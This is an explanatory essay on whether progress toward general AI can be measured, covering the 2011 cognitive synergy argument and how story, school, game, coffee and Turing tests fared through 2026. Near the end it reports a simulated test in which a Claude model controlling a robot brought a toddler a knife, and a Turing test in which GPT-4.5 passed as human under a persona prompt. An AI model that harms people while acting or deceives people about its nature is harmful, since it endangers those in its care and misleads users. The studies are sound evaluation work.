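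The 2011 paper then concentrates on one source of difficulty, cognitive synergy. This is the hypothesis that human-level AGI depends on several components that help one another, so that an incomplete set works badly. In the paper's example, an AGI needs ten critical components. A system with all ten has human-level intelligence, one with eight is dramatically impaired, and one with six or seven can hardly do anything. The numbers are illustrative, and the paper notes that no AGI theorist had produced a list of ten. Another route might need only seven components, but a system with five of those seven would be just as badly off.

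Goertzel's later work explains why losing one component might do so much damage. In *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017), each kind of memory, such as memory for facts, skills or past events, has its own process for creating new knowledge. Each process faces a combinatorial explosion, meaning that the number of possibilities grows too fast to search, as in chess. Synergy means that when one process gets stuck, another can help it.

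If a robot has to open an unfamiliar coffee tin, its planning component could try thousands of sequences of pulls, twists and pushes. Its memory of opening a jar with a similar lid would narrow these to three or four. Without the memory component, the robot would run out of time before finding any plan, rather than finding a slightly worse one.

This mechanism is plausible, but *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* defines synergy mathematically only as a step toward proving theorems about it. In 2011, Goertzel and Wigmore acknowledged that they had proved nothing and predicted that a future science of AGI would contain formal versions of their conjectures.

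The evidence from human brains is mixed. Tom Michael, a commenter who worked in neuropsychological assessment, reported that damage to any of several brain areas can impair working memory because the areas have to work together, which supports synergy. But he also said that damage to one small area can cause some rare symptoms, such as confabulation. People with amnesia can often still hold a conversation and do arithmetic. Goertzel and Wigmore compared an unfinished AGI to two-thirds of a human brain, which they thought might not be much use. Many people with serious brain injuries can still do most things, but the comparison is imperfect because injured adults learned to do those things while their whole brain was working.

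Existing AI systems are a further problem for the strict version of the hypothesis. GPT-5 scored zero on storing new memories, one of the ten abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, yet millions of people found it useful. An ability on a psychologist's list is not the same thing as a component in an engineer's design, but without a list of components, nobody can tell which systems the hypothesis applies to.

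Evolution also seems to be evidence against cognitive synergy. Rohrer pointed out that the abilities people use for abstract thought evolved after the more basic ones that all mammals use to find food and avoid threats, and that evolution kept animals broadly capable while gradually improving them. However, a mouse is a complete, simpler design, and the hypothesis concerns only incomplete versions of a complex one. So a project could accept the hypothesis and still produce results along the way if it built something like a whole mouse before attempting a whole person.

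Loosemore thought that evolution had found, by trial and error, a region of possible designs where small improvements bring small improvements in behavior, and that engineers should therefore stay as close as possible to the human design. Goertzel was more optimistic that careful analysis, followed by a lot of tuning, could produce a workable design without staying so close to the human one.

### The stronger claim

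Cognitive synergy does not by itself prevent people from measuring progress. If incomplete systems perform badly, a good test will give them low scores, but it can still rank them correctly. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a general system needs ten components and that any system's score on some task is the fifth power of the share of those components it has. A system with eight components would then score 0.8⁵, or 33%.

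| Components in place | Score | Points gained from the latest component |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 2 |
| 6 | 8% | 5 |
| 7 | 17% | 9 |
| 8 | 33% | 16 |
| 9 | 59% | 26 |
| 10 | 100% | 41 |

The scores rise slowly and then steeply, much as Goertzel and Wigmore describe, but anyone who knew the formula could work out from a score of 33% that a robot had eight components. Early progress would be hard to see in a test with 200 kitchens, because a four-component robot would make coffee in about two of them and a five-component robot in about six, a difference that could easily be luck. A larger test would solve that problem.

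A special-purpose program with none of the ten components could score 60% on the same task. It would beat the general system with eight components by a wide margin, and the one with nine by a point. Anyone who used the formula to infer its components from its score would conclude that it had nine. The test therefore can't distinguish a nearly complete general system from a program that will never lead to human-level AI.

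Goertzel and Wigmore call this situation tricky cognitive synergy. They suppose that for any given task, some system much simpler than any six of the ten components performs much better than those six. If so, every test of partial progress will favor the wrong systems. Their conclusion needs this claim, which they acknowledge goes well beyond ordinary synergy, because without it a low score would still be a reliable sign of a partly built mind.

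The size of the effect depends on the exponent. If the score were proportional to the number of components, the general system would overtake the special-purpose program after the sixth. If the score grew as the square of that number, it would take eight components, and if it grew as the fifth power, all ten. Nobody has measured such a curve, so it is unclear from the post how long a general system would stay behind.

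The claim is compatible with tests of a finished general system, because it compares the simpler program only with an incomplete one. In the toy model, a finished AGI scores 100% and easily beats the program.

The authors gave two reasons why tricky cognitive synergy might hold. Components of a synergetic system may be harder to create than components of a simpler one. They may also have to be more complicated, because each must handle interactions with many others as well as do its own job. The authors' evidence was their experience with OpenCog, the AI system they were working on. Fitting a process tightly into OpenCog tended to take more work than preparing a similar process to run alone.

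Most software engineers would recognize this, but it doesn't establish the claim. The first reason, effort, explains why a narrow project would reach a given score sooner or for less money, though a patient general project could reach the same score later. The second reason is complexity, but a complicated component can still perform well. The conclusion also depends on assuming that flexibility makes a component worse at each particular task. The post offers no evidence for this, and the evidence from OpenCog comes from one project's developers.

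Chess has since provided a partial counterexample. AlphaZero, which learned the game through a general training procedure, beat Stockfish, which programmers had spent years tuning for chess. The result shows that a more general method can win at a task specialists have worked on for decades, though it does not directly refute the hypothesis, because AlphaZero was not an unfinished human-level AGI.

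The hypothesis is also hard to test. A single task on which an incomplete general system beat every simpler program would refute it, but only years of failed attempts to match the system with a simpler program could suggest that such a task existed. By then the system might be finished.

### Other explanations for the disagreement

Goertzel and Wigmore offered their argument as a possible explanation of why capable people had failed to agree on a test. It has to do better than at least two simpler explanations. Researchers had no shared theory of intelligence, as Hall reported from the workshop, so they had no common basis for judging tests. They also had careers and projects to protect, as Rohrer noted.

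Human intelligence testing supports these simpler explanations. Rohrer observed that people have never agreed on a measure of general intelligence in humans either, despite having IQ tests, grades and standardized exams. Cognitive synergy cannot explain that disagreement, because the people who take IQ tests are not partly built minds. It is therefore probably not needed to explain the same disagreement in AI.

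Pesce (2026), in *Quacks, Ergo Duck*, uses the same comparison to reach a very different conclusion. Pesce argues that general intelligence is too general for any specific test to capture, which is why human intelligence testing has been intractable for 150 years and why AI evaluations are becoming intractable too. Pesce takes this difficulty as evidence that AGI exists, whereas the 2011 argument attributes it to systems that are not yet AGI. Since both accounts predict that tests will fail, failed tests can't show which is right. Tests also fail for ordinary reasons, such as bad questions or leaked answers.

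### Objections from the readers of the 2011 post

Goertzel reproduced several objections from an AGI email list under the post, and readers added their own. Russell Wallace thought the difficulty came from the word "general". A single test reveals little about a system that is supposed to do many things, so he thought the only fairly reliable method was a compound test made of many different tasks.

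This objection relies on a gap in the stronger claim. Even if there is a simpler program for each task, there may not be one simple program that can do them all. A hundred tasks might need a hundred programs, which together could be more complicated than the unfinished AGI.

Goertzel answered that a collection of specialized programs would do just as well as an AGI on an average of narrow tasks, until the AGI was rather advanced. If the toy test contains 20 tasks and the special-purpose programs score 60% on each, the collection also averages 60%. Writing it takes about 20 times as much work, but the score does not reflect that. Adams and colleagues called this the "big switch statement" approach, after a programming construct that picks one piece of code from a list. They hoped to discourage it by including many tasks that depend on learning, because each specialized program would then at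 least have to learn.

A reader who signed as DB commented that such a collection would still be extremely useful if another program decided which specialist should handle each problem. That is a good reason to build one, but Wallace wanted a test of general intelligence, and a system that passed this way might fail on tasks outside its list.

Goertzel and Yu (2014), in *A cognitive API and its application to AGI intelligence assessment*, proposed a measure that seems to address this problem. They defined a set of standard queries covering the main aspects of human-like intelligence and scored a system on both how well it answered them and how compact it was. A hundred separate programs would lose points for their combined size. But an outsider who sees only the answers cannot calculate the score, because it depends on the size of the system's internals.

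Tim Tyler suggested generating many tests by machine, as Shane Legg had reported doing. This would make it much harder to write one program per task, because the tasks would not exist until the test began. Tyler considered intelligence testing a solved problem. Goertzel replied that it was solved only for some forms of human intelligence, and that with machine-made tests the winner would depend on how one weighted the different kinds. Another weakness is that a machine generates tasks by a fixed procedure, so a competitor who knows the procedure can write a program that exploits its regularities but can do nothing else.

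Loosemore proposed looking at how a system had acquired its skill. A claim that a robot could pass the coffee test would interest him only if the robot could show a history of learning skills up to and including making coffee. He admitted that this was a gut feeling and that he could do little to make it rigorous.

Goertzel thought the approach was sensible but could be gamed. A team could program the robot to make coffee, then have it reveal the ability step by step, so that it appeared to be learning. The team could even defend this as a model of child development, because the brain also develops new functions as it matures.

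His reply works when the team presents the history, but it is much weaker if the examiner controls the lessons. If the team hands over its robot in January and the examiner decides in February to teach it to fold napkins, the team cannot have hidden a napkin-folding program in the robot unless they guessed the choice. Loosemore did not frame his proposal this way, but this version is close to the one kind of test Goertzel was prepared to accept.

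One anonymous reader argued that progress could be measured if developers improved only the system's basic problem-solving methods and then counted the narrow problems it could solve on its own. Goertzel agreed that this would make sense to people confident in the approach, but an outsider would still have to take the developers' word that they hadn't worked on the problems directly.

### Whether the argument is an excuse

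The post advised AGI developers not to worry too much about producing compelling intermediate results. A lack of impressive results might not mean that a project was on the wrong path, and comparing it with narrow systems on specific tasks could be badly misleading. This advice was convenient for AGI developers who had no compelling results to show, and critics could fairly ask whether it was just an excuse.

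Goertzel and Wigmore expected this charge. They wrote that they would love to have a rigorous way to test their progress, both for their own benefit and to convince skeptics, funders and possible collaborators, and that they would celebrate if anyone found one. Goertzel's other work supports this, since he proposed tests in 2008, helped with the roadmap and published his own measure with Yu in 2014. He still described metrics for partial progress as controversial and problematic in *Artificial General Intelligence*, his survey of the field from the same year (Goertzel, 2014).

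The argument is convenient even when made sincerely. Suppose that one AGI project in ten has a design that will work. If the argument is right, good and bad projects will both have weak results for years, so after five years of weak results a given project still has a one in ten chance of being good. This gives a funder a reason not to lower that estimate, but no reason to raise it. Raising it would take some other kind of evidence.

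Cognitive synergy suggests a test. Goertzel told Michael that AI systems have an advantage over people because researchers can look inside them, make small changes and watch the effects. In the toy model, the sixth component adds five points, the seventh nine and the eighth 16. If the components did not help one another, each would add roughly the same amount. A team could predict such growing gains before installing each component and publish the results. This wouldn't satisfy someone who wants to judge only from outside, since the team has to say what its components are and when it added them. Still, it would test the team's own theory, and a score that stopped rising after the seventh component would be a bad sign.

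### Tasks nobody has seen

Goertzel allowed one exception in the comments. A test could measure how well systems learn tasks they have never encountered, if the tasks were very different from one another and no competitor knew in advance which ones would be included. The examiners would watch the systems learn. He thought that such a test, done right, might keep competitors from gaming it with narrow programs or collections of them, but he warned that it would be complicated.

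Adams and colleagues similarly recommended a few dozen related, fairly broad tasks in an environment the developers could not prepare for, such as any preschool or any textbook rather than a particular one. Their video game test also included games the developers had not seen.

Keeping the task secret changes the outcome because whoever writes a narrow program has to choose its task before the examiner chooses one. Suppose the examiner picks at random from 1,000 possible tasks, and a team has written special-purpose programs for 50 of them. Each program scores 60% on its own task and nothing on any other, so the team's expected score falls from 60% to 3%. If the general system learns new tasks as well as the toy formula predicts, it matches the team with five components and is clearly ahead with six, whereas it needed all ten when the task was known.

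The test must also be varied. If the team had covered 500 of the 1,000 tasks, it would expect to score 30%, and the general system would need eight components to beat it. Tasks that look different may also need the same trick, and then a few programs could cover most of them. The anonymous reader went further, arguing that every problem belongs to a familiar category at some level of abstraction, so no problem is completely new. If so, an examiner can only make a task unfamiliar to a degree, and has to judge how unfamiliar it is to each competitor.

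The exception undermines the post's strongest claim, that on any test some simpler narrow program will do better than a partly complete AGI. The claim holds when the tasks are known in advance. When they are not, even the post's main author expected that a general system might do better before it was finished. Measuring partial progress would then be largely a problem of test design. Solving it would take a fair amount of work, because examiners need a steady supply of new tasks and have to keep them secret.

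Goertzel predicted, however, that most AGI programs would do very poorly on such a test until they reached a critical level of internal completeness, such as the point at which cognitive synergy became effective. Their abilities would then make a large jump and improve steadily afterward. He called the moment of this jump the "AGI Sputnik Moment", after the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 shocked the United States.

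The toy model behaves roughly this way. A team that added one component a year would score only 8% after six years and 33% after eight, then gain 67 points in the last two. Outside observers would have little reason to pay attention for most of the decade. A skeptic who declared the project a failure in the sixth year would be wrong, even if they had read the scores correctly.

Unlike the rest of the argument, the prediction can be checked against scores on a kind of test that people can build. Steady improvement from poor to human-level scores would count against it, as would a long series of modest gains from systems that kept adding new abilities. A jump would be weaker evidence in its favor, since scores also jump when somebody finds a shortcut or spends far more on computing. But Goertzel did not say how poor the early scores would be, how large the jump would be, or how quickly it would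 come, so a rise from 5% to 60% over two years could count as either a jump or steady progress.

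## What happened to the practical tests of 2011

Researchers mostly replaced the 2012 roadmap's four practical tests with narrower versions that a computer could score. By December 2026, AI systems had beaten such versions of the story, school and video game tests. In several cases this happened twice, first with a specialized program and a few years later with a general-purpose model not built for the task. The fourth test, making coffee in a stranger's house, was still unsolved.

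### Stories

Stories leave out most of the knowledge readers need to follow them, and in 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed testing for that knowledge one sentence at a time. His Winograd Schema Challenge is named after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contains the original example. Each schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, and the change alters what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", the word "it" means the trophy. If "small" replaces "large", it means the suitcase. Readers work this out without noticing because they know how things fit into containers.

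The examiner chooses one sentence from each pair at random and asks what the pronoun means. A program that always picks the nearest noun gets one sentence in each pair right and the other wrong, so it averages 50%, the same as guessing. People score around 95%. Levesque expected the test to be easier to mark than the Turing test and hard to game.

Some colleagues doubted the Winograd Schema Challenge from the start. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) quotes a February 2011 email from Douglas Hofstadter to Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the schemas. Hofstadter, who had once misjudged computer chess, predicted that a prize would lead very smart engineers to find "clever tricks" for this one kind of sentence without making progress on understanding. The language researcher Ed Hovy thought that a smart graduate student with the right resources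 could probably solve the challenge.

For years, no system came close to passing. The only contest, held in 2016, had six entrants and used 60 pronoun problems taken from existing texts. The best system scored 58%. Most of the others had only the knowledge needed for the published examples and did no better than chance on new ones. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reports that the first better-than-chance score on the original collection of 285 sentences was 57.1%, in 2018.

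Language models beat the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2019. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words from large amounts of text. It can work out what a pronoun refers to by checking which reading is more likely, such as "the trophy is too large" or "the suitcase is too large". In May, Vid Kocijan, a graduate student at Oxford, and his colleagues reached 72.5% with a model they had trained further on similar problems. In November, another team reached 90.1% after training its model on about 44,000 pronoun problems that crowd workers had written.

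Kocijan then joined Davis and others behind the challenge to explain what had gone wrong. They concluded that the test was natural for people and easy to score but did not measure common sense. In 37 of 273 sentences, simple word associations gave the answer away. For example, if a tree falls through a roof and something has to be "repaired", the likely answer is the roof, because people repair roofs. When other researchers tightened the scoring and removed such clues, the models' scores dropped significantly. Many models that chose the right noun could not pick the right explanation from a list.

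The designers also recognized that they had been wrong to assume that because people use common sense to resolve these pronouns, a machine would have to as well. They had considered asking for explanations, which would have made the test harder to game, but did not know how to mark them.

Most of this evidence concerned models with special training on pronoun problems. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 got about 88% of the original sentences right with no such training. Contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in a model's training data, could explain part of this result. OpenAI found signs of overlap for nearly half the sentences. But the score on the rest was only about three points lower, so memorization cannot explain most of GPT-3's success.

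The roadmap's story test used questions about a whole text, unlike Winograd schemas, which test one sentence. The closest large benchmark to the story test was SQuAD, which Stanford researchers released in 2016. It has more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, and the answer to each is a stretch of words in the passage. Scores on SQuAD rose quickly.

In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang, also at Stanford, added one irrelevant sentence to the end of each passage. In one passage, John Elway led the Broncos to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question was which quarterback was 38 in that game. Jia and Liang added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." A leading program then changed its answer from John Elway to Jeff Dean. The average score of 16 published programs fell from 75% to 36% on the altered passages. People's scores fell less, from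 about 93% to 80%.

The programs had learned to look for words that resembled the question, a shortcut a skeptic might have expected in 2011. Their scores on the unaltered test still rose. In January 2018, entries from Alibaba and Microsoft narrowly beat the human benchmark of 82.3% exact answers, although nobody had shown that programs of this kind understood the passages.

General-purpose models have since gone well beyond picking out a phrase, and can answer open questions about long documents, summarize them and explain their answers. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for reading and writing but only 40% for vision. The vision score matters because the roadmap's version of the story test included stories told on video.

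### School

The most sustained attempt on school tests was Aristo, a program from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. The institute chose science exams because the questions draw on many kinds of knowledge and come with an official answer key. In 2015 and 2016 it ran a public contest with $80,000 in prizes for answering eighth-grade multiple-choice questions. Hundreds of teams took part, and the winner scored 59.3%, compared with 25% for guessing. The leading entries relied mainly on searching large collections of text for passages that matched a question and one of its answers.

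In September 2019 the institute announced that Aristo had scored more than 90% on the eighth-grade New York Regents science exam and more than 83% on the twelfth-grade one. Aristo combined eight methods. Some looked up sentences or counted how often words occurred together, and others reasoned over small stores of facts. The largest gains came from methods based on the new language models that had just beaten the Winograd schemas. The team had trained these models further on exam questions.

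Aristo's team left out exam questions that had diagrams or required a written answer. A student who gets 90% on multiple choice can usually also explain the answers, label a drawing and learn next year's material, none of which Aristo could do. A narrow method had therefore passed a school test, as the skeptics of 2011 would have expected.

In 2023 OpenAI had GPT-4 sit whole exams, essays included, without training it for any of them. It earned the top mark of 5 on American Advanced Placement exams in biology, statistics and US history, but only 2 on the two English exams. In a trial at the University of Reading in England, Peter Scarfe and colleagues submitted exam answers written by GPT-4 under the names of 33 invented psychology students. Markers failed to flag 94% of the submissions, and the invented students' grades averaged about half a degree class above those of real students. In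 July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

These results come close to one of the final tests, earning a university degree. The Reading trial covered only five modules, and the system did not have to attend classes, work in a group or remember material over the academic year. But such models can now do the written part of an undergraduate degree. In 2008, Goertzel suggested enrolling AI systems in online courses. Students can now have AI agents complete their coursework, which is probably not what he intended.

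These achievements came in the reverse of the order suggested by the roadmap's outline of child development. Adams and colleagues put preschool and picture books near the start and high school much later. GPT-4 passed college-level exams but scored zero on vision in Hendrycks and colleagues' framework, so it would have struggled with a curriculum that begins with pictures. Measuring progress by school grade makes sense only if machines learn in roughly the order children do.

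### Video games

Of the 2011 tests, the video game test is the one researchers came closest to running as written. In a 2015 *Nature* paper, DeepMind described DQN, a program that learned to play 49 Atari 2600 games from the screen image and the score. It used the same design and settings for every game.

DQN's network looks at the last four frames and estimates, for each joystick action, how many points the player will eventually collect after taking it. At first the estimates are random. After each move, the training procedure nudges the estimate toward

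points just won + 0.99 × the best estimate for the next screen.

Information about a reward therefore spreads backwards, one move at a time, to the actions that led to it. DQN scored more than 75% as much as a professional human tester on 29 of the 49 games. It scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must climb ladders and dodge a skull before earning any points. A program that begins with random moves almost never reaches the first reward, so it gets almost no feedback to learn from.

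Agent57, which DeepMind announced in 2020, was the first program to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games of the standard Atari set. It learned a range of strategies, some for scoring points and others for finding screens it had rarely visited, and a controller learned which strategy to use at each stage. This approach enabled it to beat the benchmark on Montezuma's Revenge.

Both programs needed far more practice than people do. DQN played each game for about 38 days, while the human tester had about two hours. Agent57 needed nearly 80 billion frames, or more than 40 years of continuous play, to pass the human benchmark on its slowest game. Later programs removed most of this gap. In 2021 EfficientZero, from researchers at Tsinghua University, scored higher than the human benchmark on the typical game in a set of 26 after two hours of play on each.

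Needing less practice did not give the programs broader skills. DeepMind trained a new network from scratch for each game, and the Breakout network could not play Pong. In 2017 researchers at the company Vicarious trained a similar program on Breakout and then moved the paddle slightly up the screen. Its score collapsed, though a person would hardly notice the change. As with AlphaZero, a fairly general learning procedure produced only narrow programs.

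General-purpose language models came to games with wide knowledge but no practice. In February 2025 Anthropic had Claude 3.7 Sonnet play Pokémon Red, a 1996 role-playing game in which the player explores a large map and collects eight badges. It won three badges, whereas an earlier Claude model had failed to leave the starting house. That May, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro became the first of these models to finish the companion game, Pokémon Blue, in a project run by an independent engineer, Joel Zhang. It took 813 hours, and about 406 on a second run, while people usually need around 25. In August 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 finished Pokémon Red in 6,470 steps, about a third as many as OpenAI's earlier model o3 needed.

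These models had help from a harness, the software that gives a model its task, stores its notes and carries out its actions. Zhang's harness read the layout of the map from the game's memory and gave it to Gemini as text, because the model had trouble reading the screen. He kept improving the harness during the first run but left it unchanged for the second.

The models had also learned about Pokémon before they started, since the web is full of guides to it. Gemini relied on this knowledge so much that it spent many hours looking for a cup of tea to give to a guard, although the tea exists only in the later remakes of the game. Finishing Pokémon does test long-term planning and recovery from errors, but the 2011 test was to learn an arbitrary game from experience, and Pokémon is far from arbitrary. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games invented by its designers, is closer to the test in the roadmap.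 AGI Society notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard harness in September 2026.

### Coffee

By December 2026, robots had made coffee in prepared settings and done other chores in homes they had never seen. In none of the best-documented trials did a robot make coffee in an unfamiliar home, which Hall's rules for the coffee test require.

Several robots can make coffee. Researchers at Edinburgh, MIT and Princeton built ELLMER, a seven-jointed arm that takes its plans from a language model (*AI-Powered Caffeine Machine*). Electronics360's *AI robot tackles coffee-making while also tackling real-world challenges* (2025) reported that it made coffee while adapting to obstacles. Memo, a wheeled robot from Sunday Robotics, fills and tamps the coffee filter, locks it into an espresso machine, starts the machine and hands over the cup. Jacobs describes this demonstration in a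 kitchen in Mountain View, California, in *The age of household robots might finally be here*, but does not give the number of attempts or say that the kitchen was new to the robot.

The most informative coffee result comes from the company Physical Intelligence. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues) describes a single model that controls several kinds of robot. The model made espresso about as reliably as an earlier one that the company had trained specifically for espresso. But espresso was in the new model's training data, so the result shows that a general model can match a specialist at a known task, but it doesn't show that the model can work out an unfamiliar machine.

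The team also tested the same model in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. They gave it 14 sequences of three to six instructions for jobs such as tidying, opening furniture and wiping up spills, and it followed most of the instructions. It could also push down the plunger of a French press, although the company had collected no robot data for that task.

The robot failed at longer new tasks. When asked to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, it could not do it, so a person coached it aloud, step by step: open the air fryer, pick up the sweet potato, and so on. The team then used these coaching sessions to train a second model to give the instructions, and the robot did about as well without a person. Hall allowed the robot to ask questions, so a householder who talked it through every step might technically comply with his rules. But the householder would be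 supplying the plan, and planning is a large part of what the test is meant to measure.

Figure, another robot company, ran the largest documented trial in strangers' homes. In September 2026 it published results for Helix 2.5, a model for its humanoid robots, from 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area where it had collected no data. The robots tidied a living room, folded towels and made a bed. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes the rules. Figure fixed the scoring criteria beforehand and used one unchanged version of the model per task in all the homes. None of the toys, towels or bedding had appeared in the training data for the tasks. In the living room, the robot had to put 13 to 15 toys in a basket, taking no more than a minute for each. A towel counted only if its four corners met to within about an inch. Figure gave no credit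 for partial success and counted an attempt as a failure if a person intervened for safety.

The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, according to Леви's column *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* in the Russian newspaper *Kommersant*. Figure also trained a version on the same task data but without Index, its large collection of videos of people doing everyday things. That version succeeded about 9% of the time. Since nothing else differed, the improvement came from Index.

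This is good evidence that a robot can carry a skill into a new house, but weaker evidence about the coffee test, because Figure had taught the robots each of the three jobs elsewhere, and the jobs involve no buttons, hot water or unfamiliar machines. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* notes that Figure itself cautions that general humanoid robotics is unsolved.

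*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a September 2026 project at Stanford and Caltech, instead used a general-purpose model, GPT-6 Astra, to steer a humanoid robot about 1.3 meters tall around a kitchen it had never seen. Astra explored the room, recorded where things were, and used ready-made skills such as walking, grasping and opening a drawer. The robot gathered the coffee bags on the kitchen island, though it did not make coffee, and threw out spoiled milk and juice cartons. When asked for medicine, it used stored images to work out which drawer to open and fetched the medicine. Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* lists the limits: two tasks in one laboratory kitchen, five built-in skills, long pauses while Astra computed its next step, finger motors that overheated, and video sped up as much as 14 times.

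Other household trials are further from the test. *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) reports that the SeeLight S1, a Chinese robot, fetched bread, heated fried chicken and served breakfast in under eight minutes, but in a model apartment. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a February 2026 survey of robot abilities for the research group Epoch AI, found that laundry folding and tidying were the only tasks robots had convincingly performed in unfamiliar homes. It put cooking simple meals at an early research stage and judged that nobody had yet tested whether robots could adapt to new appliance controls. The French press and air fryer results are relevant to that question, but they cover only a few appliances.

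The robot's body is only part of the difficulty. *can claude teach me to make coffee* describes an informal trial in which a person acted as the hands and followed instructions from the language model Claude 4.5 Sonnet. It reports three mistakes that Claude could not recover from without human help, and estimates that an experienced person would take seven minutes to make coffee in an unfamiliar house. That is one serious error for every 2.3 minutes of human work, but the rate is very rough because it comes from one attempt with a 2025 model.

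Robots might pass these tests the way they met a similar set of household challenges. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published the "Humanoid Olympic Games", with events such as opening a door with a round knob and using a key. He thought home robots were 15 years away, but robots met many of his challenges within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Physical Intelligence met them by collecting up to nine hours of data for most of the tasks and training its general model on each. Rivière and Denain put its average success rate at about 52% and found no evidence that a robot that could open one lock could open another.

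Somebody could probably pass the coffee test in the same way, with a general model and a lot of coffee data. Hall thought the cost of hand-coding would rule out such shortcuts, and did not foresee a company buying training data in bulk. People who wear cameras or use Figure's phone app add about 35 minutes of video to Index every second, or nearly six years a day. If a robot trained on that video makes coffee in a stranger's kitchen, some people will say that it learned to do housework, and others that it has the old database of coffee machines in a new form. In an interview for WFTV's *Home robots still struggle with real-world navigation and tasks*, Alper Canberk of Sunday Robotics described the question as whether a model is learning "transferable structure or simply exploiting familiarity".

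### The Turing test

A language model passed the Turing test, which was supposed to come last, before any machine had passed the coffee test. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, ran a series of Turing tests with language models and Weizenbaum's 1960s program ELIZA. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), they found that judges took the best version of GPT-4 for a person in 49.7% of conversations, compared with 66% for actual people. They repeated the experiment under controlled conditions in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), and GPT-4 reached 54%, compared with 67% for people.

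In both experiments a judge talked to one partner at a time. Turing's own version is harder for the machine, because the judge can compare it with a real person. Jones and Bergen (2025) used this version in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Each judge had five-minute conversations with a person and a machine at the same time, then decided which was the person. Judges who could not tell the two apart would pick the machine half the time.

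| System | How often judges chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a humanlike character | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1, told to play the same character | 56% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without the character | 21% |

Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human significantly more often than they picked the real person. They picked LLaMa 56% of the time, which was not significantly different from an even split. Both models passed the test in the important sense that judges could not pick out the machine.

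The last two rows show how little the test measures general ability. GPT-4o could write programs and pass exams, and ELIZA swaps pronouns, yet judges were about equally good at spotting them. The persona made the difference. The researchers told the models to act as a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang, and without these instructions GPT-4.5 won only about 36% of the time. Eugene Goostman also had a persona, but his served to excuse bad answers, while GPT-4.5 could hold a normal conversation. Few judges in the 2023 experiment were testing intelligence. They said they went mainly by writing style (35% of decisions) and by social and emotional manner (27%).

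In 2011, Goertzel and Wigmore reported broad agreement on tests like Turing's. Fourteen years later, a model had passed one, and the debate about whether AGI had arrived continued much as before. The difference Goertzel and Wigmore saw between final tests and practical ones existed partly because no system had yet come close enough to passing a final test for people to look for its weaknesses.

### How each test fell

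| Test | Beaten by a narrow method | Passed by a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas | 2019, with training on similar problems | 2020 |
| Questions on a short passage | 2018 | Early 2020s |
| School science exams | 2019, multiple choice only | 2023 |
| Atari games | 2015 to 2020, with a new player for each game | Not the main route |
| A whole commercial game | No | 2025, for famous games and with a harness |
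| Five-minute Turing test | No | 2025, with a persona |
| Coffee in a stranger's house | No | No |

The Winograd entry for 2019 is a borderline case because the winning systems were broad language models with narrow extra training. The robots that met Holson's challenges are also borderline cases.

The middle column supports the skeptics of 2011. Special-purpose systems beat the scorable versions of the story, school and game tests, in ways that taught little about how to build a general system. The right-hand column is harder to reconcile with tricky cognitive synergy, the claim that simpler special-purpose systems beat an incomplete general one at every task. Almost anyone would call GPT-4 incomplete, yet it did better at schoolwork than Aristo, which a good laboratory had spent years developing. Physical Intelligence's general robot model matched the special-purpose systems at making espresso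 and folded laundry faster than they did. In these cases breadth helped with the particular task, whereas under the 2011 argument it should have been a handicap.

A defender of the argument can reply that a language model is the simpler special-purpose system, whose purpose is text, rather than an incomplete general system.

### Whether language models count as narrow

One argument for calling language models narrow is that they learn mainly to continue text, and nearly everything they do well is something people have written about at length. A team that had prepared for only 50 of the 2011 examiner's 1,000 tasks would fail, but a model trained on most of the public web has in effect prepared for nearly all of them. A model's performance also depends on how familiar the material is. In 2023 a Princeton team led by Tom McCoy asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a simple letter-shifting cipher.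 It got 51% right when the decoded message was a likely sentence and only 13% when it was an unlikely one, although the procedure is the same.

Knowledge in text does not always carry over to action either. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written scenarios and then in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved sensibly in the written scenarios. When they controlled the robot, they often misread their surroundings, and one of the smaller models, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. People who know not to do this usually don't need to be reminded when they are in a kitchen. The researchers designed the situations to bring out failures, so the rates don't show how often this would happen in a real home.

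The counterargument is that a language model's skills carry over from one kind of task to many others. Unlike Deep Blue, GPT-4 could explain checkmate. It could also translate the explanation into Portuguese, turn it into a quiz for children and write a program to mark the quiz, and nobody had built any of these abilities separately. The "big switch statement" cannot do this, because each of its specialist programs handles only its own task.

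Language models have also begun to apply their abilities outside text. OpenAI promoted Astra mainly as a model for operating computers, but Berliner Zeitung reports that in one test it used a pair of robot arms to place a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts. On a harder task it succeeded in 2 of 20 attempts.

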